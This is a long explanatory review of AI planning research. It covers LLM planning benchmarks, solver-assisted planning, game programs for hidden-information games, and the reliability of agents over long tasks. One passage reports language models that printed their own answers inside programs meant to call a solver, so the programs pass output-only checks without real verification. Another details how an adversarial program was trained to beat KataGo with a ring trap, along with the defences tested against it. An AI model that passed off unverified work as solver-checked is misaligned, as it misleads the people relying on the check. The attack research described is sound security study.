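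A paper's date can mislead because recent papers sometimes test old models. Debnath's group published in October 2026 but tested a much older model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), from the same month, includes Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is also several generations old. In 2025, before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, researchers reported failures on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 now have successors too, so the scores in the table probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026.

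### How close the plans come to the shortest

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, while *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a model finds the shortest one. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which a few *goal blocks*, buried in separate towers, had to form a new stack. The prompt listed the facts in shuffled order, so the model had to work out which blocks stood on which before it could plan.

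This design makes the shortest plan easy to calculate. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, unstack and put down. Moving an uncovered goal block onto the new stack also takes two. The lowest goal block stays where it is. With n goal blocks, and depth(b) for the number of blocks on top of goal block b, the least cost is

C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(n − 1).

In the smallest task of one series, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Clearing these ten blocks takes two actions each, and moving block 3 takes two more, for a total of 22, which is the number of steps in Gemini's plan.

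These tasks have none of the deadlocks that make finding a shortest Blocksworld plan NP-hard in general. Each covering block can go straight to the table, and each goal block moves at most once, so a short special-purpose program could produce the shortest plan every time. Gemini's achievement was to find this method unaided and apply it without error over hundreds of steps.

| Series | What grows | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
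| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Towers | height of 12 towers, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 |

In the Grand Challenge series, Gemini found a shortest plan for every task up to 422 steps. It then failed at 502, succeeded at 536 and failed on everything longer. In High Towers it was perfect up to 275 steps, then alternated between success and failure until its last success at 619. Bohnet and colleagues call this range a "zone of instability". In both series, every plan Gemini produced was either the shortest possible or invalid. It wrote only 16 steps for the most extreme Harvest task, which needs 1,614.

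Successful answers used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, or roughly 23,500 tokens for a 500-step plan. Failures clustered at the highest token counts. This is consistent with the model tracing each tower in writing, block by block, until it runs out of room or loses its place. The researchers also rewrote the tasks as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. In this form, Gemini found shortest plans for 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge tasks. One of these plans had 1,284 steps, but Gemini failed on the easiest task.

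A much smaller share of Gemini's valid plans were optimal when each tower held two goal blocks. About two-thirds were as short as possible in Harvest, against little more than a quarter in Interleaved Harvest. Most of the others were 25 to 35 per cent too long. With eight towers, LAMA found the 84-step optimum and Gemini's plan had 110 steps. With twelve, the optimum was 152 steps, Gemini's plan had 182 and LAMA's had 260. Bohnet and colleagues give a success rate of about 58 per cent for both series in their main discussion, but their detailed results contain far fewer valid plans, as the table shows.

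They also concluded that classical search reaches its limits on these tasks. A*, which guarantees a shortest plan whenever it finishes, solved only the smallest task in High Towers, and LAMA solved 7 of the 33 Grand Challenge tasks. But each planner had only 60 seconds per task, a thirtieth of the time Corrêa's group allowed. The planners would surely have solved more tasks with more time, though exponential growth makes it unlikely that A* would have solved the largest ones.

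### Two kinds of planning ability

Counting a model's valid plans measures several skills at once. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure them separately with 1,040 questions of eight types. Some questions concern a single step, such as whether a truck can unload now. Others concern the whole space of states, such as whether every plan must put a package in the truck at some point.

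They borrowed a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and it sets the chance of a correct answer at σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The version that best balanced fit and simplicity uses two abilities and multiplies the results:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a model's first ability is 3 points above a question's difficulty and its second is 2 points below. Its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11 per cent. Improving the first ability alone cannot raise that chance above 12 per cent.

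The first ability, *operational reasoning*, covers which actions are possible and what they do, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, *structural enumeration*, covers what a planner can ever reach and what it must pass through on the way, and it barely changed. When asked to name actions based on whether they could ever become possible, the models were right about 3 per cent of the time. They did far better when given an answer to confirm or reject.

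An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B helps locate the weakness. The model scored 57 per cent on questions about reachable facts, and 70 per cent when the prompt included a complete list of the reachable states. When the model instead had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35 per cent. This was mostly because the program described the task wrongly, and the model's answer was correct whenever its program was.

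Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, which left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves many tasks that need more than one-step reasoning, which is a reason for caution about the flat line. However, it scores poorly in Sokoban, where most of the difficulty is avoiding dead ends. That is consistent with surveying a whole state space still being hard.

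### Letting a solver do the search

If a model handles ordinary language well but searches badly, a separate program can do the search. In this hybrid approach, the model translates a request into a formal language such as PDDL, and a solver finds the plan. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes the plan itself and other programs check it.

The solver's guarantee covers only the description it receives. If the model omits the condition that the truck must be at the depot before loading, the solver may return a plan that loads the truck while it is ten miles away. Such errors are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what models do, reports that model-written PDDL usually follows the rules of the notation, but that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of it described the right task on the Planetarium benchmark.

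The choice of formal language matters a great deal. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied jobs in which actions take different lengths of time and can overlap, as in cooking a meal. They tested four smaller or cheaper models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on tasks with 5 to 100 actions. They counted an answer as correct only if the schedule was valid and took the least possible time. When the models wrote the schedule themselves, accuracy fell from 96 per cent with 5 actions to 5 per cent with 100. When they translated the task for CP-SAT, a solver for scheduling and similar problems, accuracy averaged 94 per cent and was still 83 per cent with 100 actions.

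Translation into PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations, averaged only about 5 per cent. To require that loading finish before driving starts, the model writes a single constraint on two times for CP-SAT. In PDDL2.1 it has to invent a fact such as "loading done", add it to the effects of loading and the preconditions of driving, and keep the goal consistent with both. If it omits one link, the solver may still return a plan, but for a different task.

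To test whether the solver was causing the failures, Zhang and colleagues had the models list the actions, durations and dependencies in a neutral format, which an ordinary program then converted into PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1 to 79.3 per cent, so the models could describe most of the tasks correctly and had mainly failed at writing the PDDL. The CP-SAT route reached 98.8 per cent on a set of kitchen tasks, but only 46.1 per cent when events changed the task midway and the model rewrote the whole description. When the model edited only the affected constraints, accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent.

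Reasoning models also often start solving problems they have been told only to translate. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 cases in which they had told a model to leave the solving to a program. In 85 per cent of them, the model's reasoning started to solve the problem anyway, often reaching a complete answer. This used about a quarter of the reasoning tokens, usually to no purpose, since the program then worked out the answer again.

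Of the programs that ran, 9 per cent contained some or all of the model's own answer, and a few simply printed it. If the printed answer is correct, such a program passes any test that checks only its output, although the solver has verified nothing. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was right, while 32 per cent of the programs that ran their own search found the correct solution. Warnings in the prompt reduced the model's own solving by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues removed 97 per cent of it, with no loss of accuracy, by replacing the numbers and names in the problem with placeholders that the program filled in only when it ran.

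## Planning against opponents who hide information

In the truck, Blocksworld and scheduling tasks, nobody works against the planner. Game-playing programs face an opponent, so they search over both sides' moves. This works well if both sides see the whole game state. If the opponent knows something the program does not, ordinary search gives wrong answers. Researchers have only recently found good substitutes for very large games.

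### Search when both sides see the board

Suppose a chess program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +5 or −3 to the program, and the replies to B lead to positions worth +1 or +2. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −3, B is worth +1, and the program plays B. *Minimax search* repeats this calculation from the bottom of a tree of moves and replies up to the current position. In 1948, Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program that used it. The program estimates how good each position is where its search stops, much as a classical planner uses a heuristic.

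Modern programs learn these estimates. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. Its neural network has a *policy* output, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a *value* output, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The search uses the policy to choose which moves to examine and the value to judge positions without playing every line to the end.

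The search adds one position to its tree at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, which in its standard form is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, a move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.5 and 60 tries scores 0.63. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and 15 tries scores 0.69, so the search tries it next, although its average value so far is slightly lower.

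KataGo trains by *self-play*, playing many games against itself. The policy output learns to imitate the moves the search preferred, and the value output learns to predict who won. Since search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, each round of games gives the network better examples.

### A bluffing game with two cards

A small card game shows why this method fails when a player can hide information. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a King or a Jack, with equal chances, and Bob cannot see which. She can give up her chip or bet another one. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding another chip. If he calls, Ann shows her card, and she wins the pot with a King or loses it with a Jack.

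With a King, Ann should always bet. The table gives her average winnings per game, in chips, for different ways of playing the Jack.

| Ann bets with a Jack | Bob always calls | Bob always folds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never | +1/2 | 0 |
| one time in three | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| always | 0 | +1 |

If Ann never bluffs and Bob knows it, he folds whenever she bets, and she wins nothing on average. If she always bluffs, he always calls, and she again wins nothing. If she bluffs one time in three, she wins a third of a chip per game whatever he does. She has to choose those times at random, because Bob could exploit any pattern he noticed.

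To find this number, let q be the probability that Ann bets with a Jack. When she bets, she holds the King with probability 1/(1 + q). If Bob calls, he loses two chips against a King and wins two against a Jack, so he earns (2q − 2)/(1 + q) on average. If he folds, he earns −1. Calling and folding earn the same when q = 1/3. The same reasoning from Ann's side shows that Bob should call two-thirds of the time. These strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

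The value of Bob's call depends on what Ann would have done with the other card. Suppose she holds the King. Bob cannot know that, so from his position a call is worth −2 if she never bluffs, −1 if she bluffs one time in three and 0 if she always bluffs. Her bluffing also affects the value of her King. Once Bob has adjusted to her habits, betting the King wins her one chip if she never bluffs with a Jack and two if she always does. A minimax search that starts at Bob's decision cannot calculate these values, because it only covers what happens afterwards.

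Simple self-play also has trouble here. If Ann bluffs often, Bob learns to call. Ann then learns to stop bluffing, Bob learns to fold, and Ann starts bluffing again. They can repeat this cycle without ever settling on the equilibrium.

Poker programs dealt with hidden cards by working out a strategy for all possible hands together. This was feasible because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, and programs reached superhuman level in the two-player game by 2018. The method needs more computation as the amount of hidden information grows.

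### Ataraxos

Stratego is a board wargame with far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including soldiers of different ranks, bombs and a flag, and wins by capturing the other player's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, and the game tree has about 10^535 nodes, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash. DeepMind (2022) considered game-tree search unworkable at this scale, so DeepNash played without it.

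Ataraxos uses search. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built it from three parts, as they describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026.

The first is a policy-value network, which learns by self-play. Stratego uses two such networks, one for arranging the pieces and one for moving them. To prevent the circling described above, the training method pulls the policy towards random play and limits how much each update can change it. In the card game, such a pull would keep Ann from swinging all the way between always bluffing and never bluffing. The pull and the updates both start large and shrink during training. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

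The second part is a belief network, which estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It learns from self-play games, in which the computer has access to the pieces' true identities.

The third is the search before each move. Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate many plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, tries out candidate moves on them with its own network playing both sides, and averages the results. It then adjusts its policy for this one decision, in the same way as during training, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. In its main match, it used 1,000 simulated continuations, each 40 moves deep, and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

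Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. But when Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the network's original policy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the network's rating without search. The simulated opponent is a copy of Ataraxos, so without the penalty, search finds moves that work only against that copy.

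The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and was ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks, was paid extra for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. DeepNash had won 19 and lost 9 at the 2023 event, and Niemeijer was one of the players who beat DeepNash.

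Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and took about 160 million games, while training DeepNash cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million and took 5.5 billion games.

The same design worked in three other games:

- **Barrage Stratego**, with eight pieces a side. The network without search beat three of the world's top four players in 50-game series. With search, it beat Niemeijer again, with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws.
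- **Hanabi**, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Ataraxos set records with two to five players. The two-player version averaged 24.65 points out of 25.
- ***Dou dizhu***, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. Ataraxos beat the two leading programs over 10,000 deals each.

### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against other players.

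Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million. It draws a few hundred of them at random, builds a small game from these, and computes an approximate equilibrium while looking further ahead. Earlier methods had to include every position connected by a chain of "I think that you think that I think", and in this game there can be 10^18 of those. Obscuro shortens the chain by dropping a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This occasionally discards a relevant position, so the method has no general guarantee. Obscuro can still bluff, which a program would never do if it assumed its opponent could see everything.

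Too much randomness made Obscuro play worse. It chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when it calculates that doing so is safe. This version scored 70 per cent against one that randomised more freely. Extra thinking time had diminishing returns. Doubling it from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second gave a score of 56 per cent against the version with less time, while doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave 52 per cent.

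Generals.io is closer to a military problem. Two players expand their armies across a map, moving at the same time, and each sees only the area near their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained for seven days on four GPUs (specialised processors). The network beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial.

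The network trained through plain self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. Researchers had long assumed that methods based on game theory would clearly outperform such general-purpose learning when information is hidden, as MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* recounts. The network also seems to have learned to estimate hidden facts without a separate belief network. After the armies had met, but before the enemy's base was visible, one part of the network focused on the correct block of the map on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing.

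### What the victories depended on

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion moves, which would take about 6,600 years at one move per second, but its simulator handles millions of moves per second. The Generals.io simulator reaches 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU, and the researchers checked it by replaying 10,000 real games, all of which matched exactly.

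The rules of these games are also fixed and completely known, and every game ends with a clear result. Even so, the Generals.io network could not learn at first with the bases at their normal distance, because random play almost never captured one. The researchers started with the bases a few squares apart and gradually separated them, the kind of adjustment that is easy to make in a simulator.

A military staff can simulate a campaign many times, but it has no large set of replayable wars to check the simulator against. If the simulator is inaccurate, a program trained on it may learn strategies that fail in the real conflict. The belief network needs practice games that reveal what the opponent was hiding, but real opponents may never reveal it. New weapons or allies can change the rules, and governments may disagree about what counts as winning.

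### More than two sides

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. If Ann bluffs one time in three, she wins at least a third of a chip on average, even if Bob plays perfectly and knows her strategy. Large programs only approximate such strategies, but the guarantee gives their training a clear target.

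The guarantee fails even for two players when they have shared interests. Suppose two allies each choose to attack from the north or the south, and each gets one point if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. "Both north" and "both south" are equilibria. If one ally learned the first and the other learned the second, each plays an equilibrium strategy and both get nothing. Self-play can hide this problem because copies of the same program learn the same conventions. The Hanabi scores came from such copies playing together, so they are weak evidence of how well Ataraxos would do with human partners.

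A third player adds the problem of alliances. Suppose three players divide three chips by majority vote. An equal split gives everyone one chip, but any two players can agree to take 1.5 each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded player can then offer one of them two chips to switch sides. No strategy guarantees anyone a fair share, because the other two can always combine. *Dou dizhu* avoids this problem because its rules fix the teams. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that supports free-for-all games, but they left the problem of learning to play them for future work.

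Programs can still do well without a guarantee. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although poker gives players little opportunity to form alliances. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time, depends on alliances. Meta's program Cicero, which played Diplomacy in 2022, combined a language model that exchanged messages with the other players and a planning program that predicted their moves and chose Cicero's. Its developers reported in *Science* that over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

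Cicero relied on records of human games as well as self-play. Its planner favoured moves that people might plausibly make, because a strategy that works among copies of a program may make no sense to human allies. Cicero is good evidence that a program can negotiate with people in a game with fixed rules, but not that it can do so successfully when players have studied it and agreed to work against it.

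### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Strong programs can be beaten even in Go, which should in principle be safer than any of these games because it has two players, no hidden information and opposed interests. The best Go programs play far better than any human, but Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

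The attacker was trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to KataGo's network outputs but not its internal workings. Its first version got KataGo to end the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked this method and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

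More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the attack. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent when it examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

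KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but training the attack further made it work again in a slightly different form. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In each case below, the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

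| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attacker and defender | 42% |
| A transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 78% |

The third defence used a transformer to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small areas, and *ResTNet* (2024), a paper on another transformer-based defence, points out that the rings usually cover much of the board. But the transformer program was vulnerable to them too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

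The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. In the alternating rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. They also suggest trying learning methods designed for hidden-information games, such as DeepNash's, which aim more directly at an equilibrium.

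Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness in Ataraxos in 20 games is real evidence that it is hard to exploit, but people used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring trick. An attacker that can play millions of practice games against a copy of a program is a much harder test.

A program's win rate measures how well it plays against the opponents it has met. Security depends more on *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain from the program's mistakes. In the card game, always bluffing earns Ann a chip per game against someone who always folds, but nothing against someone who has worked out what she is doing. A determined adversary can buy or copy a planning system, search for such a mistake in private, and use it only when it matters. Keeping the system secret helps less if it resembles a public one. Without further training,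 the attacker trained against KataGo won only 6 per cent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, but the human expert beat Leela Zero with the same trick.

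## Carrying out a plan when the world model is wrong

KataGo had the exact rules of Go and still lost to the ring attack. A planner that sends trucks along real roads may also have the wrong rules, because a person wrote them or a program learned them. A plan is valid if it works under those rules, so a valid plan can still fail on the road.

In the truck example, the plan "load, drive, unload" can be valid and still fail. The description may omit a precondition, such as the road being open. The planner may lack a relevant fact, for example that a courier has already collected the package. An action may not work, as when a forklift drops the package. Or a person may react to the plan, as when the manager at A sees the truck is late and gives the package to another carrier.

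### A closed road

In a version of the example with a third depot, C, roads run from A to C and from C to B, as well as directly from A to B. The planner again returns a plan to load the package, drive to B and unload. The truck loads the package, meets a barrier halfway to B and returns to A.

Monitoring like Shakey's would show that the truck is back at A with the package still on board. But if the planner corrects only the state and keeps the old rules, it will send the truck down the direct road to the barrier every time it replans, because that still looks like the shortest route.

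The planner therefore has to correct its rules as well. In PDDL, driving needs a new precondition:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?from ?to - depot)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?from) (road-open ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (truck-at ?to) (not (truck-at ?from))))
```

The updated starting state lists the roads to and from C as open and leaves out the road from A to B, which therefore counts as closed. The planner now returns the plan "drive to C, drive to B, unload". This correction is right only if a closed road kept the truck at A. An engine fault could also have kept it there, in which case the detour would not help.

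Replanning also works only if the goal can still be reached. If the truck started with fuel for only two trips, driving to the barrier and back leaves too little for the detour. A planner that allows for unexpected events would have kept some fuel in reserve or had the road checked before the truck left.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues built these steps into a travel-booking system in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. A classical planner decides what to book, and language models make the individual bookings. After each booking, a monitoring program checks the result. If the booking failed, the system tries again. If it succeeded but conflicts with the rest of the plan, for example because of its timing, the system updates the PDDL description and makes a new plan. The same distinction applies to the truck, which should retry loading that fails one time in ten but needs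 a new plan when it meets a closed barrier.

### How step failures add up

Suppose a plan has 32 steps, each step works with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the steps fail independently, the plan succeeds with probability p^32.

| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 19% | about 14 |
| 99% | 72% | about 69 |
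| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. Raising p from 95 to 99 per cent makes the achievable plan about five times as long.

Repairing failures has the same effect as preventing them. If each step fails 5 per cent of the time and the agent catches and repairs four failures in five, 1 per cent of steps still go wrong (0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01). The chance of completing all 32 steps of a plan then rises from 19 to 72 per cent. Repairing half of the failures raises it to 44 per cent.

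The calculation assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. On each turn, it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. They counted each later addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The model still made more mistakes when its history contained more wrong answers. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

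### Whether agents have a half-life

The formula p^n also assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has collected data on how success changes with the length of a task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate fits those data fairly well. Each agent then has a half-life h, and it completes a task of length t with probability

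S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord took this model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, and at a constant failure rate they would have completed about 6 per cent of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

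Some of METR's own results already fitted a constant failure rate less well. If the rate were constant, the task length for 80 per cent success would be about a third of the length for 50 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at between a quarter and a sixth.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, to the formula:

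S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. k was below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6 for most, and was about 0.37 for people. The table applies both formulas to an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
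| Longest task with 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The two formulas agree at ten hours but differ greatly at high reliability. METR's own type of curve fits the data about as well as the formula with k, but gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that the length of task an agent can complete with 99 per cent reliability is deeply uncertain. Much useful work requires at least that level of reliability.

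Even the observed fall in the failure rate may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, and the failure rate within each task never changes. Across all the tasks, 28 per cent of attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts that survive nine hours, only 7 per cent fail in the tenth, because nearly all of them are attempts at the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first analysis, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve of this kind can never rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task.

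Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations because they show how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, no result clearly showed a falling rate, and the rate seemed to rise for several of the strongest models. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task.

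Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. The language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer list of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect in the first model and about half of it in the second. When Qwen3-8B received the correct answer to step 24 and started the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short chain. This suggests that dividing a long job at points where someone can check the intermediate result would reduce errors.

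Other tests also differ on the shape of the decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that a constant rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a faster decline than a constant rate predicts, and suggests that agents persist in their mistakes. One model succeeded on 22 per cent of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33 per cent. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, above the roughly 34 per cent that a similar calculation from that average would predict. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents controlling a body can fail after a few actions, while web agents can remain reliable over a similar number of steps.

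The step arithmetic is therefore a reasonable first estimate for one agent on one kind of task. A rate measured on software tasks is weak evidence about the rate in another field, and estimates at 99 per cent reliability are mostly extrapolated.

### Tools that stop working

An agent's failure rate also depends on how often its surroundings behave in ways it did not expect. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks, such as finding a customer's refund status, and 1,665 software tools. Each tool takes some kinds of information and returns others, such as taking an order number and returning a refund status. The agent cannot see the whole collection, so it has to search for useful tools as it works. Every task needs at least five different tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

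When all the necessary tools worked, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.06 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 per cent. The researchers then replaced some of the tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one way to reach the answer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30 per cent when only one way was left, and to 11.36 per cent when the only way left was the longest. The extra steps explain part of this last drop, since longer tasks were also harder when nothing was broken.

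The faulty tools either returned an error message, did a related but different job, or returned a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. The silent failures did the most damage. After such a failure, GPT-5.4 used the wrong value in a later step 56 per cent of the time. None of the models examined closely ever used an error message as a value in this way, although they sometimes went on looking for the next tool as if the call had worked.

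In 72 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures on the unblocked tasks, the agent obtained some useful information, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again. Before 78 per cent of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agents had already found a tool that would have brought them closer to the answer, but they tended to use whichever tools they had found most recently.

GPT-5.4 also gave up in 77 per cent of its failures, although it was told that every task had a solution. When agents were told to keep going after a wrong answer, most improved by less than five percentage points. The weaker models searched mainly forwards from the information they had. They rarely searched backwards from the answer they needed, the method STRIPS used to find plans in 1971.

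All the tasks come from one simulated business, and each model could write at most 8,192 tokens at a time, which may have limited its reasoning. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail in real shops, but the comparison between silent and visible failures does not depend on them.

### Finding the cause and changing the plan

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a test that closely resembles the closed road. They started with command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and looked for a condition its solution depended on, such as being able to write files to a certain folder. They then changed that one condition without telling the agent, and kept the task only if it was still solvable.

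| Set of tasks | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed | Average of seven models, original | Average of seven models, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless Terminals | 97.0% | 74.5% | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 93.2% | 71.7% | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 56.2% | 39.8% |

The researchers chose changes that would defeat the original method, so these drops are larger than random changes would cause. They also kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, which gave it an advantage.

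On the Endless Terminals tasks, models recovered an average of 72 per cent of their lost performance when the instructions described the change, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 78 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47 per cent. Weaker models more often repeated the method that had just failed.

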